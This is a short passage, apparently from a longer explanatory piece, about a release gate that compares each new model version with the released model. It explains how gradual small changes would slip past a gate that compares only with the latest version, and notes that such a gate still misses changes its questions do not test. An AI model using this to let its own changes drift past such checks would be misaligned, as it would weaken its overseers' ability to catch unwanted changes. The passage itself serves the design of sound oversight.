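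The gate has to compare each new version with the released model. If it allowed a 1% difference from the latest version instead, it would have accepted all 100 sleeps in the earlier example. Even when comparing with the released model, the gate would miss changes that its questions don't test. Learning is also meant to change some of the model's answers, so somebody would have to decide, for each question, whether the answer may change.
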